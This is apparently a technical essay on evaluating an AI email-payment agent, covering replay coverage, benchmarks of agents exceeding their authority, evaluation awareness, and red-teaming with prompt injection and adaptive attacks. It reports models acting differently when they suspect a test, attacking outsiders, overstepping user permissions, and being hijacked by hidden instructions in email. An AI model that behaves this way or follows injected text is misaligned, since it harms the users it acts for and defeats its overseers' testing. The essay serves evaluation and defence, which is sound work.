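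Test awareness could make a model's measured attack rate too low. If a model suspects a test in a share s of its runs and never attacks in those, its measured rate is (1 − s) times its rate in the other runs. If Mythos 5.1 suspected a test 90% of the time, its measured 0.3% would mean a rate of 3% when it suspected nothing. It would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs for awareness to explain the whole fall from Mythos 5's 60%. For Opus 5.5, 300 independent runs without an attack would put the upper bound at 1.0%. If it suspected a test in 80% of them, only 60 runs would be evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the bound would be 4.9%. Both bounds are too low because the 300 runs are three repeats of 100 scenarios, so they are not independent.

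Measurements from inside the models suggest that awareness is common but well short of 99.5%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness had shaped a choice in 35% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. Those audits used different scenarios, so the comparison is rough, but it makes a real improvement in the newer models more likely than not, though of unknown size. cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often awareness matters but says little about whether it makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

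More realistic tests would help settle this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes test runs that models could not reliably tell apart from real use. If a newer model's rate stays low in such tests, awareness of being tested is a much weaker explanation for the low rate.

A model can also conclude that its surroundings are fake without suspecting a test of its conduct. This may make it more reckless, because nobody real seems to be at risk. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. But such statements don't excuse the behaviour, because models also make them when their surroundings are real. During the incident, Mythos 5 said that a real maintainer was simulated, often for bad reasons, such as the presence of a file of instructions for an AI coding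 assistant in the project. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI finding that a model reasoned that it was in a simulation in 0.76% of real internal traffic. Good conduct by a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, but they recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says that nothing is real.

### What carries over to authority violations

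None of the 20 categories in OpenAI's study covered acting without permission. The closest was asking for unnecessary confirmation, which is the opposite fault. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this much less often than GPT-5.2. A model that asks for confirmation less often might also act without permission more often, but the study didn't measure that.

The chat forecasts also covered only the next reply and excluded business accounts, file attachments and traffic from developers' own applications. The mail agent works for businesses, reads attached invoices and acts over many steps. Its developer can reasonably expect replay to estimate how often common faults occur in the agent's written answers to within a factor of two or three. The evidence is much weaker for rare faults that depend on tools, such as unauthorised payments.

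OpenAI has since applied the method to behaviour more closely related to authority violations. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. It reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol and was better at staying within its authorised scope. In the institute's challenges, however, Astra tried to attack outsiders in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for Sol.

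The two tests counted different things, and Astra's belief that its tools were fake may have raised its rate in the second. Both results could still be right, because employees' coding tasks probably seldom combine repeated failure with a chance to succeed by attacking a stranger, and the institute built its challenges around that combination. Replay can show how a new model handles the situations in the old traffic, but a model that does better in those situations may do worse in one the traffic rarely contains.

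## Whether the corpus covers the situations an agent can meet

Replay tests only the situations in the corpus, so the mail agent's developer may try to show that the corpus omits nothing important. The developer first sorts the situations the agent can meet into kinds, such as "an invoice from an approved supplier" or "a request to change bank details". If the corpus contains every kind, and the agent behaves the same way in all situations of the same kind, a replay with no violations shows that the agent will not exceed its authority in any situation it can meet.

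Unlike the statistical bound, this coverage argument still holds when traffic changes. If the 3,000 traces are a random sample, about 30 involve changed bank details, and 30 clean runs are compatible with a violation rate of nearly 10% in such threads. If a wave of bank mergers raised these threads' share of mail from 1% to 20%, the agent's overall violation rate could reach about 2%, twenty times the original bound. But if the agent treats all such threads alike, 30 clean ones imply that the rest are clean too, whatever their share of mail.

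Completeness and uniformity are both strong assumptions, and they are hard to satisfy together. A corpus can easily cover broad kinds of situations, but the agent may not behave uniformly within them. Dividing them into narrower kinds makes uniform behavior more likely but leaves far more kinds to cover.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose the developer describes each situation by five factors: the tool the agent might use (12 options), the class of resource it would affect (4), the principal it is serving, meaning the person or company it acts for (3), the source of its latest instruction (5), and the pressure that might push it to overstep, such as a vague instruction (14). These factors give 10,080 combinations, so 3,000 traces can cover at most 30% of them. If every combination were equally common, a random sample of 3,000 would cover about 26%. Real mail covers fewer because most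 of it falls into a few common combinations.

Some of the 10,080 combinations make no sense and need no test, but the list also omits situations an agent can meet. It allows only one pressure at a time. The 14 pressures can form 91 pairs, which would add 65,520 combinations. The list also has no factor for how much the agent has already done in the session. A corpus can cover every combination on a list and still miss a fault that depends on a factor the list lacks.

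A single coverage score can hide gaps even in the listed factors. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes five coverage measures for agents, including the share of intended language models that the developer has tested, and combines them as a geometric mean. A zero on any measure makes the total zero, but a developer who has full marks on four measures and has tested only half of the intended models still gets a total of 87%.

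### Combinatorial testing

Developers of ordinary software have the same problem, and one way to deal with it is combinatorial testing. They test every combination of values within each small group of factors, such as each pair, rather than every combination of all the factors. Each trace of the mail agent contains ten pairs of factor values, so a well-chosen set of far fewer than 10,080 traces, called a covering array, can cover all the pairs.

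The set needs at least 14 × 12 = 168 traces, because pressure and tool are the factors with the most values and each pairing of the two needs its own trace.

| What the corpus has to include | Traces needed, at least |
|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 168 |
| Every combination of three | 840 |
| Every combination of four | 3,360 |
| Every full combination | 10,080 |

A corpus of 3,000 could therefore cover every combination of three factors, but not every combination of four. Traces taken from real mail will probably cover far fewer. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes how to measure the share of combinations that any existing test set covers. The developer can use this measure to find the missing pairs and write traces for them, which takes little work and is worth doing.

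The case for testing only small combinations rests on studies of past software failures, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) carried out between 1999 and 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors cause most failures, and all or nearly all failures involve no more than six. For example, a two-factor fault might appear only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. But testing pairs alone is not enough, and LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites studies in which testing all pairs could identify anywhere from 50% to 97% of faults. NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six factors, which in several studies caught every fault that exhaustive testing caught. For the mail agent's five factors, that would take at least 3,360 traces.

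This evidence probably does not carry over to language models. In ordinary software, many faults lie in conditions that a programmer wrote, and most such conditions mention only a few variables. A language model has no such list of conditions, and any detail in its context can affect what it does. *TestifAI* (2026) describes how researchers have used covering arrays to produce varied inputs for neural networks. These inputs are useful, but producing them doesn't show that a model's failures involve only a few factors.

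Wan and Wang (2026) provide a more direct test in *M³-Test*, using models that answer questions about pictures. They took 1,500 questions and altered the picture in 20 ways, such as blurring it, and the wording in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors. They then tested all 400 combinations of one picture change and one wording change. Two Qwen models answered many questions correctly in the original form and after each change alone, but 26% to 29% of those questions failed under at least one combination. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed, so an affected question failed on average in no more than about nine of its 400 combinations.

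Wan and Wang had all the results, so they could check how many affected questions a smaller test would have found. A covering array of 25 combinations, which paired every type and strength of change, found 53% to 57%. Starting with the strongest changes found 65% to 68% with the same number of tests. Starting with the combinations that had most often made other models fail worked best, finding about 80%.

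Random variation explains little of this, because about 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang ran them again. However, the models were small, and blurred pictures are very different from payment permissions. The study still gives the mail agent's developer reason not to rely on pairs alone and to collect combinations that have caused problems for other agents.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

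A list of factors can't include a situation that nobody thought to describe, but the developer can use the corpus to estimate roughly how often new situations will turn up. Suppose the developer classifies the traces into patterns, based on which tool calls they contain and what prompted those calls, and finds 40 patterns that each occur in only one of the 3,000 traces. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a new pattern is 40/3,000, or about 1.3%.

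Of the 3,000 traces in the corpus, 40 have a pattern that no other trace shares. If one trace is removed at random, the chance that its pattern is missing from the other 2,999 is therefore 40/3,000. The next run from the same traffic has almost the same chance of showing a pattern absent from the corpus. At 10,000 runs a day, the agent would at first meet such patterns about 130 times a day.

The number of patterns that occurred exactly twice helps to estimate how many remain unseen. If 40 patterns occurred once and 20 occurred twice, a related formula gives 40²/(2 × 20) = 40 unseen patterns, with an average frequency of about 1 in 3,000 runs. A standard 95% interval for the chance of a new pattern would then be about 0.8% to 1.9%.

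*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods to software testing from ecology, where researchers use them to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Each test input is treated as an individual animal, and what the program does with it, such as the path it takes through the code, is treated as the species. In one example, a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program, ran for a week on an image-decoding library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had come up exactly once, so the next input had about a 7 in 1 million chance of revealing a new path. After 24 hours, the chance was down to about 8 in 10 million. The fuzzer found no crashes all week.

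The estimates of how many paths remained were less reliable. They implied that after 12 hours the fuzzer had found 78% of the paths it could reach, and after 24 hours 98%. Measured against the total that Böhme estimated at the end of the week, the shares were about 91% and 94%. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that this fuzzer changes its sampling as it learns, whereas the formulas assume that the chance of each kind stays roughly fixed.

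For the mail agent, the most important condition is that the traces are sampled at random from real traffic. If the developer wrote two traces for every pattern, no pattern would occur just once and the estimate would be zero, whatever customers sent. Böhme also stresses that the estimates apply only to inputs that the sampling could have produced. A corpus drawn from English-speaking customers can't be used to estimate how often French mail would contain new patterns.

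Böhme argues that if testing has exposed no error, the chance of meeting a new kind is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, since any error still to come would be a new kind. For the mail agent, that bound is 1.3%, about thirteen times the 0.1% bound the developer got by counting clean runs. The bound can also be too low, because it is an estimate. If every pattern occurred at least twice, the estimate would be zero, though 3,000 clean runs can't rule out a violation rate just under 0.1%. The Good-Turing figure is more useful as a measure of how often the agent will act without any precedent in the corpus.

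### The rising cost of new discoveries

A developer can lower the 1.3% by adding traces, but each new pattern will take more traces than the last. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured this in almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time, but finding one more bug in the same time might take twice as many machines, and the next bug twice as many again.

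The study estimated the effect of extra machines by speeding up the clock in recorded sessions. This assumes that machines can share work without overhead, so new discoveries would take more computing power than estimated. The number of program features reached followed the same pattern, and *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a separate seven-day experiment in which code coverage also grew roughly with the logarithm of time.

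If the mail agent's patterns behaved this way, another 3,000 traces would reveal about 28 new ones. The next 28 would take 6,000 more traces, and the 28 after that another 12,000. The chance that the next trace shows a new pattern would halve with each doubling of the corpus, from 1.3% to 0.7% and then 0.3%. Customers' mail may not follow the same curve as a fuzzer's inputs, but it probably also includes many rare situations. Random traffic is therefore an inefficient way to find them, and developers also generate situations deliberately.

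### Situations that benchmarks leave out

*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeAudit, a tool for generating situations that existing agent safety benchmarks miss. A language model first lists sequences of tool calls that a user might trigger, and looks for a step in each where something could go wrong. For example, a search for "billing head" might return both an employee and an outside contractor. The model then turns each sequence into test cases with different users and circumstances. The main experiments used 500 cases for each environment, such as email or travel.

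One of these cases would suit the mail agent's corpus well. A user asks the agent to reply to an email about an invoice and use the payment link in that email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from a different, forwarded thread. A corpus in which every inbox holds only one invoice could not expose this mistake.

Chen and colleagues judge whether a case is new by turning the old benchmark into rules. A language model writes a rule to prevent each failure in the benchmark, and the team reduces these to between 7 and 20 per environment. The team adds the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time, rerunning the remaining cases after each addition and dropping any that the agent now handles safely. Cases that are still unsafe at the end count as uncovered. The table gives the uncovered share of all generated cases, averaged over four environments from each benchmark.

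| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

Chen and colleagues say in summary that more than 20% of unsafe behaviour was left uncovered. That is fair as an average, but the uncovered share was above 20% in only 19 of the 36 pairings of model and environment. The three models in those pairings are also small and old. In a further test on five environments, the uncovered share was between 6.6% and 13.4% for GPT-5 and between 27.8% and 46.4% for Qwen3-32B.

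The difference between those two models is a problem for the measure, because the situations a benchmark includes don't depend on which model takes the test. SafeAudit counts a case that stays unsafe as a gap in the benchmark, whether the benchmark has nothing like it or the model has a suitable rule and fails to apply it.

The grader, a small language model with a reported accuracy of 91.5%, is another source of uncertainty. Replacing it with GPT-4.1 lowered the uncovered rate for email from 56.4% to 45.8% and raised the rate for banking from 37.8% to 43.6%. SafeAudit still found more uncovered cases than the simpler method it was compared with, so the choice of grader doesn't overturn the main finding.

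The procedure may also miss faults that appear in only some runs. In one email environment with 12 rules, a case counts only if it looks unsafe 12 times in a row. If the agent misbehaved in 80% of runs regardless of the rules, the case would count only about 7% of the time.

For the mail agent, SafeAudit is more useful as a source of new traces than as a measure of completeness. The developer would have to relabel the cases, because SafeAudit looks for unsafe outcomes rather than authority violations. In some of its scenarios, the user has told the agent to choose without asking, so a harmful choice could still be within the agent's authority.

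### Pressures that lead agents to overstep

AuthorizationBench, a test set by Zhang and colleagues, is closer to what the developer needs. It uses their definition of a violation, which does not depend on harm. To build it, they collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority and wrote a contract for each, containing the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task and the specific actions the user did not authorise. In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum, but posting there from the user's account is a violation.

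The test environment does not block the forbidden action, and the agent can also finish the task in an authorised way. A violation therefore reflects what the agent chose to do without a permission check to stop it.

The 14 pressures in the mail agent's list come from this benchmark. Five arise from the user's own instructions or settings, such as an old instruction that no longer applies but still seems to. The other nine arise elsewhere, such as when the permitted route takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. One is having so much material that the agent loses track of an early limit, which closely matches Yue's account of her inbox. Only two of the 14 involve a malicious outsider.

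Zhang and colleagues expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure. They ran each task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of agent software, for 6,864 runs in all. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, and the rate for individual configurations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Every task contains a pressure to overstep, so these figures don't estimate the violation rate in ordinary use.

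In a comparison using 87 pairs of similar tasks, agents overstepped their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious instructions. A corpus made up mostly of attacks would therefore miss situations in which agents overstep at least as often. The lower rate doesn't show that attackers are less dangerous, because the malicious texts were fixed in advance rather than adapted to each agent.

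A corpus built from reports of damage would have a different gap, because many violations that cause no direct harm would probably go unreported in real use. In the benchmark, tasks in which overstepping caused no direct harm accounted for 36.6% of all violations.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This suggests that the corpus should include traces in which the agent should ask, though it doesn't prove that asking prevents violations. Unlike many real users, the simulated user was always available and never changed its mind.

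AuthorizationBench also has gaps, and Zhang and colleagues describe its 14 pressures as a starting point. Its 12 ordinary pressures, 10 settings and 2 levels of stakes make 240 combinations, but it has only 168 tasks with ordinary pressures, so at least 72 combinations have no task. The grader agreed with a human on 97 of 100 verdicts about authority, but it checks only for the forbidden actions listed in each contract, so an agent that oversteps in some other way still passes. The runs were also short, limited to 35 turns.

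### Differences within a kind

Even if the corpus included every kind of situation, the coverage argument would fail if the agent behaved well in a recorded situation but badly in another of the same kind.

Ordinary software has a similar problem with code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. A test may run a line with a value that works and never try the value that breaks it. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs and measured how many planted faults each set caught. The correlation between coverage and faults caught was low to moderate once they controlled for the number of tests in a set. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* cites a finding that the number of bugs rises with coverage. The two results are compatible, because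 a fuzzer that runs longer also tries more inputs.

Coverage can still show that part of a system is untested, and aviation rules on code coverage and driving standards on unknown scenarios use it this way within larger safety arguments. But coverage is weak evidence that the tested parts work. Wan and Wang cite an evaluation of neural networks in which activating more of a network's internal units did not reliably expose more defects.

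Language models can respond very differently to situations that a developer would group together, as they did when Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests. The software around a model also affects its behavior. On the same AuthorizationBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs with one kind of agent software and 18.9% with another.

Earlier events in a session can matter even more. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven open models 400 harmful requests in simulated environments such as a bank account or an email program. They made each request after the agent had completed between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model handled safely.

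| Model | No earlier tasks | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7% | 38.8% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.6% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.1% | 45.6% | 57.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 59.1% | 62.2% | 74.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 53.1% | 60.2% | 62.8% | 67.4% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 61.8% | 67.7% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.8% |

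Every model was safer after 20 tasks than at the start, though the earlier tasks had nothing to do with safety. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to the ordinary requests in the history, rather than to the agent's replies. Llama 3.3 70B still gained 56 percentage points when the replies were replaced with unrelated text, but only 2 when the requests were replaced. The explanation fits some models less well. Qwen3.5 9B, for example, gained 20 points with its requests replaced, more than the 14 it gained with the real history.

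The study's users asked for something harmful, so it measured refusal rather than whether agents respect a user's limits. It also excluded closed models. Agents may violate a user's authority more often in longer sessions, because an early instruction can fall out of the context window. That may not happen in 20 short tasks.

The mail agent's developer should therefore record where in a session each trace begins. Cutting long sessions into separate tasks and replaying each from a fresh start would test the agent only in the condition where these seven models did worst. A corpus of mid-session prefixes could make the agent look safer than it is on a customer's first request. Sorting traces into early, middle and late parts of a session would make behaviour within each kind more uniform, but would raise the number of combinations from 10,080 to 30,240. The 3,000 traces can cover at most a tenth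 of those.

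## Why passing says little about an attacker, and what red-teaming adds

The mail agent's tests so far show how it behaves when nobody is trying to steal from its customers. Ordinary pressures can make an agent exceed its authority, but a thief can search for an input that causes this and send only that one.

### The average and the worst case

Let p(x) be the probability that input x turns up in ordinary use, and v(x) the chance that the agent violates its authority when it does. The violation rate is an average over ordinary traffic:

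violation rate = Σ p(x) v(x)

An attacker cares about the largest v(x), which the average of v(x) barely constrains. Suppose one email always makes the agent pay a stranger, and would arrive by chance once in a trillion runs. It adds one in a trillion to the violation rate, and the chance that a random sample of 3,000 traces contains it is three in a billion. But an attacker who finds the text can send it every time, which makes the violation rate on their emails 100%.

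The clean pass limits how common such inputs can be in ordinary mail. If the violation rate is at most 0.1%, then at most 0.2% of ordinary runs can put the agent in a situation where it has at least a 50% chance of overstepping. But an attacker needs only one such situation and doesn't have to find it in ordinary mail.

A single text can also hit many customers at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an email with a hidden instruction that goes to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that summarises it. Suppose 0.5% of a thief's texts work, and whether one works depends only on its wording. If the thief sends a different text to each of 1,000 customers, about five lose money. If all 1,000 get the same text, there is a 0.5% chance that they all lose money, and otherwise nobody does. The expected number of victims is five either way,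 but a thief who can test the text beforehand will send one that works.

### Several tries at the same target

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.5%, this gives 4.9% for 10 tries, 39% for 100 and 99.3% for 1,000.

Real tries are rarely independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on one customer in 20 and never on the others. The average success rate is again 0.5%, but after 100 tries per customer the attacker has almost certainly beaten the vulnerable 5% and nobody else. The share of customers beaten is therefore 5%, not the 39% given by the formula. Fixed differences between targets can only lower the share relative to the formula. Learning raises it, because an attacker who studies each failure makes the next try more likely to work.

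Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 shows how large the departure can be, because it reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The attacks were prompt injections, and those for coding and computer use came from Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. The table covers models with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards. Its last column applies the formula to the average success rate.

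| Test | Model | Successful tries | Scenarios with a success | Scenarios predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 tries each | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 19 |
| Coding, 200 tries each | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 24 |
| Coding, 200 tries each | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Computer use, 200 tries each | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 14 |
| Browser, 10 tries each | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 12 |
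| Browser, 10 tries each | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 125 |

In the first row, about 25 of 8,000 tries succeeded, an average of 0.31%. All of the successes were in seven scenarios, where the success rate was about 1.8%. In each of the other 33 scenarios, all 200 tries failed. A company that runs one agent in one setting needs to know which group its setting resembles, and it can't learn that from the average.

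When few attacks succeed, chance can easily produce a difference of a few scenarios, so such differences mean little. When Anthropic switched on its safeguards in the coding test, the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. The safeguards probably didn't make those scenarios easier to attack.

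An attack with a low success rate on one try can also have a high success rate over many. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from tests in which the model operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single try succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 tries succeeded in 78.6% of cases. With safeguards, the figure for 200 tries was 57.1%. If every try had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in practically every case, so some scenarios were much harder than others.

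### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attacks

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures. The method that takes the least effort is a fixed attack set, a list of attacks written in advance and not adjusted to the system under test. In an adaptive attack, a person or program revises the attack in response to how the system behaves. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, for a stated number of tries.

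A developer can replay a fixed attack set on each version of a model, which makes versions easy to compare, but the results can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to break its developer's rules). Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

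Two of the defences try to keep the model focused on the user's request, one by marking which text it can trust and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. The team tested both on AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents handle tasks such as banking and messaging. Its fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human attackers in an online competition with more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks against the first defence and 178 against the second.

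Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so they assumed attackers with plenty of computing power and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. Few people who want to steal from the mail agent's customers have those resources. Three studies from 2026 used less powerful attackers:

- He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, used six automated attacks that observed only how the agent behaved.
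- Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, gave a small model up to ten rounds to revise a deceptive web page. It knew how the defence worked but had no access to its code or weights.
- Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, allowed six rounds, in which the attacker learned only how often each attempt succeeded.

The table gives some of their attack success rates. SnapGuard checks screenshots for planted instructions, while PIGuard and DataFilter screen text before the agent reads it.

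| Study | Defence and agent | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Average across defences, Qwen3-4B | 21.7% | 41.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SnapGuard, browser agent | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SnapGuard, agent that sees only screenshots | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| Ma and colleagues | PIGuard, GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | DataFilter, GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 33.4% |
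| Ma and colleagues | PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 4.6% |

The first row probably overstates the effect of adaptation. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they picked for being vulnerable. They also reported the most successful attack of each type for each defence, and the best of six results on 40 cases is probably partly luck. The rise was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points, for their second model, Llama 3.1 8B.

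SnapGuard's result is more striking because both attacks started from the same 180 pages. Nearly all of its alarms had come from incidental features of how the fixed pages looked. Adaptation made much less difference to most of the other defences in that study, because they were already failing. Against all but SnapGuard and two others, the fixed pages succeeded at least 87% of the time and adaptation added at most 7.3 points. The defences that adaptation weakened most were therefore the ones that had looked best on the fixed set, and a developer would have been most likely to choose them.

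A low attack success rate on a fixed set may also have nothing to do with the defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence Ma and colleagues added to that model would have looked excellent.

In a few tests, mostly of weak defences, the fixed attack did better than AutoDojo's adaptive one. This happened because AutoDojo starts from existing attacks but has to return a new one that differs from all of them, even if an old one works better. A real attacker would use the old one, so a developer who has both scores should take the higher.

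Surviving one adaptive attack doesn't mean an agent will survive another. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive methods the same budget as their own, AutoDojo. Against GPT-4o mini with no defence, the best of the four succeeded 23.1% of the time and AutoDojo 52.4%. With the DataFilter defence, the figures were 5.7% and 33.4%. Against another defence, DRIFT, one of the earlier methods did better than AutoDojo.

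An attack's success also depends on how much the user's instructions specify. With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of tasks where the user had specified everything, but in 54.2% of those where the user told the agent to do whatever some document said. The mail agent's normal work lies between the two, since a customer asks it to pay an invoice and the invoice supplies the amount and the account. Defences that restrict the agent's actions, whatever it has read, generally resisted attacks better than filters did.

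### A public competition

Automated attackers may miss what people would find. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and two government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often, at 4.8%, in the setting closest to the mail agent, where agents call tools such as email or payment functions. The success rate was 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding.

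In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final message, but the action alone is an authority violation. The more robust models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. Opus 4.5 met the final-message condition in only about a quarter of these cases, so its 0.5% attack success rate would be about 2% if the competition had counted every violation.

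The number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Successes would have become rarer if participants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses and could count each only once. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could reword a working attack and count it again. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The steady rise in successes therefore doesn't show that the models had an endless supply of different weaknesses.

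Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants had the unusual advantage of seeing the whole conversation before the attack and knowing exactly which action to aim for. But the rates are averages over all participants, from novices to experts. Four of the five largest groups of similar attacks each came from a single participant. Even with less information, an expert attacking the mail agent could succeed much more often than the average participant did.

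The competition also shows that the results of a fixed attack set depend heavily on which model the attacks were collected from. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 would therefore have looked immune to a developer who tested it only with attacks collected from Qwen3 VL.

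### Attackers as a share of all traffic

An attack success rate describes what happens once somebody attacks. To get a violation rate for all runs, the developer also needs the share of runs that contain an attack. If that share is η, the attack success rate is a, and the violation rate in other runs is r, then:

violation rate = (1 − η) r + η a

Suppose one email in 1,000 contains an attack and 20% of attacks succeed. Attacks then add 1 in 5,000 to the violation rate. That is only a fifth of the upper bound the developer got from the clean pass, but at 10,000 runs a day it means two thefts a day. Even an agent that obeyed every attack would add just 1 in 1,000, almost exactly the bound. The clean pass is therefore compatible with an agent that has no resistance to attacks, as long as attacks are rare in the traffic the traces came from.

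*SCARCE* applies this idea to jailbreaks. It simulates attacks on Llama 3.1 8B in which another model revises its request for up to 20 turns. It assumes that ordinary users contribute almost nothing to the fleet's rate, so the rate is η times the attack success rate. With one attacker per 1,000 users (η = 0.001) and attacks succeeding 5% to 25% of the time, the rate is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 4,000.

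SCARCE scores how closely each response resembles known failures, using the internal activity of a model that judges safety, instead of counting such rare failures directly. It raises the score threshold in steps and multiplies together the shares of responses that pass each one. It then uses labelled examples to correct the share of high-scoring responses into a share of jailbreaks. The estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

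Under its assumptions, the method guarantees at most a 5% chance that its estimate is 20 or more times the true rate. This gives a lower limit on the true rate, one-twentieth of the estimate. A developer who wants to show that an agent is safe needs an upper limit, which the guarantee doesn't provide.

The estimate also depends on the attacks it was calibrated with. When the researchers switched to a different style of attack and kept the old correction, the error rose to about 42%. Refitting the correction reduced the error to 2.9%, but refitting requires labelled examples of the new attacks, which a developer won't have for an attack nobody has seen.

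The share of attackers, η, is harder still to estimate, because it is an assumption and won't stay constant. If word spreads that a certain email makes the mail agent pay, η could rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 within days, and attackers will use the email that works. With a at 90%, the violation rate from attacks would then be 0.9%, or 45 times the first estimate, even though the agent hasn't changed. The developer should therefore calculate the rate for several values of η and a, and treat the results as scenarios.

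### What success and failure in red-teaming show

One successful attack proves that a violation is possible under the test's conditions, however many other runs are clean. It doesn't show how often the attack works. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half still worked on the more robust models. The developer should rerun each attack perhaps 20 times to estimate its success rate. What the red team knew also matters, because an attack that relies on a customer's private messages is less worrying than one that a stranger could use.

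A failed search is harder to interpret. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that some email within an attacker's reach would make the agent pay. Call this probability q, and let d be the chance that the red team would find such an email if it exists. If the team finds nothing, the probability falls to:

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

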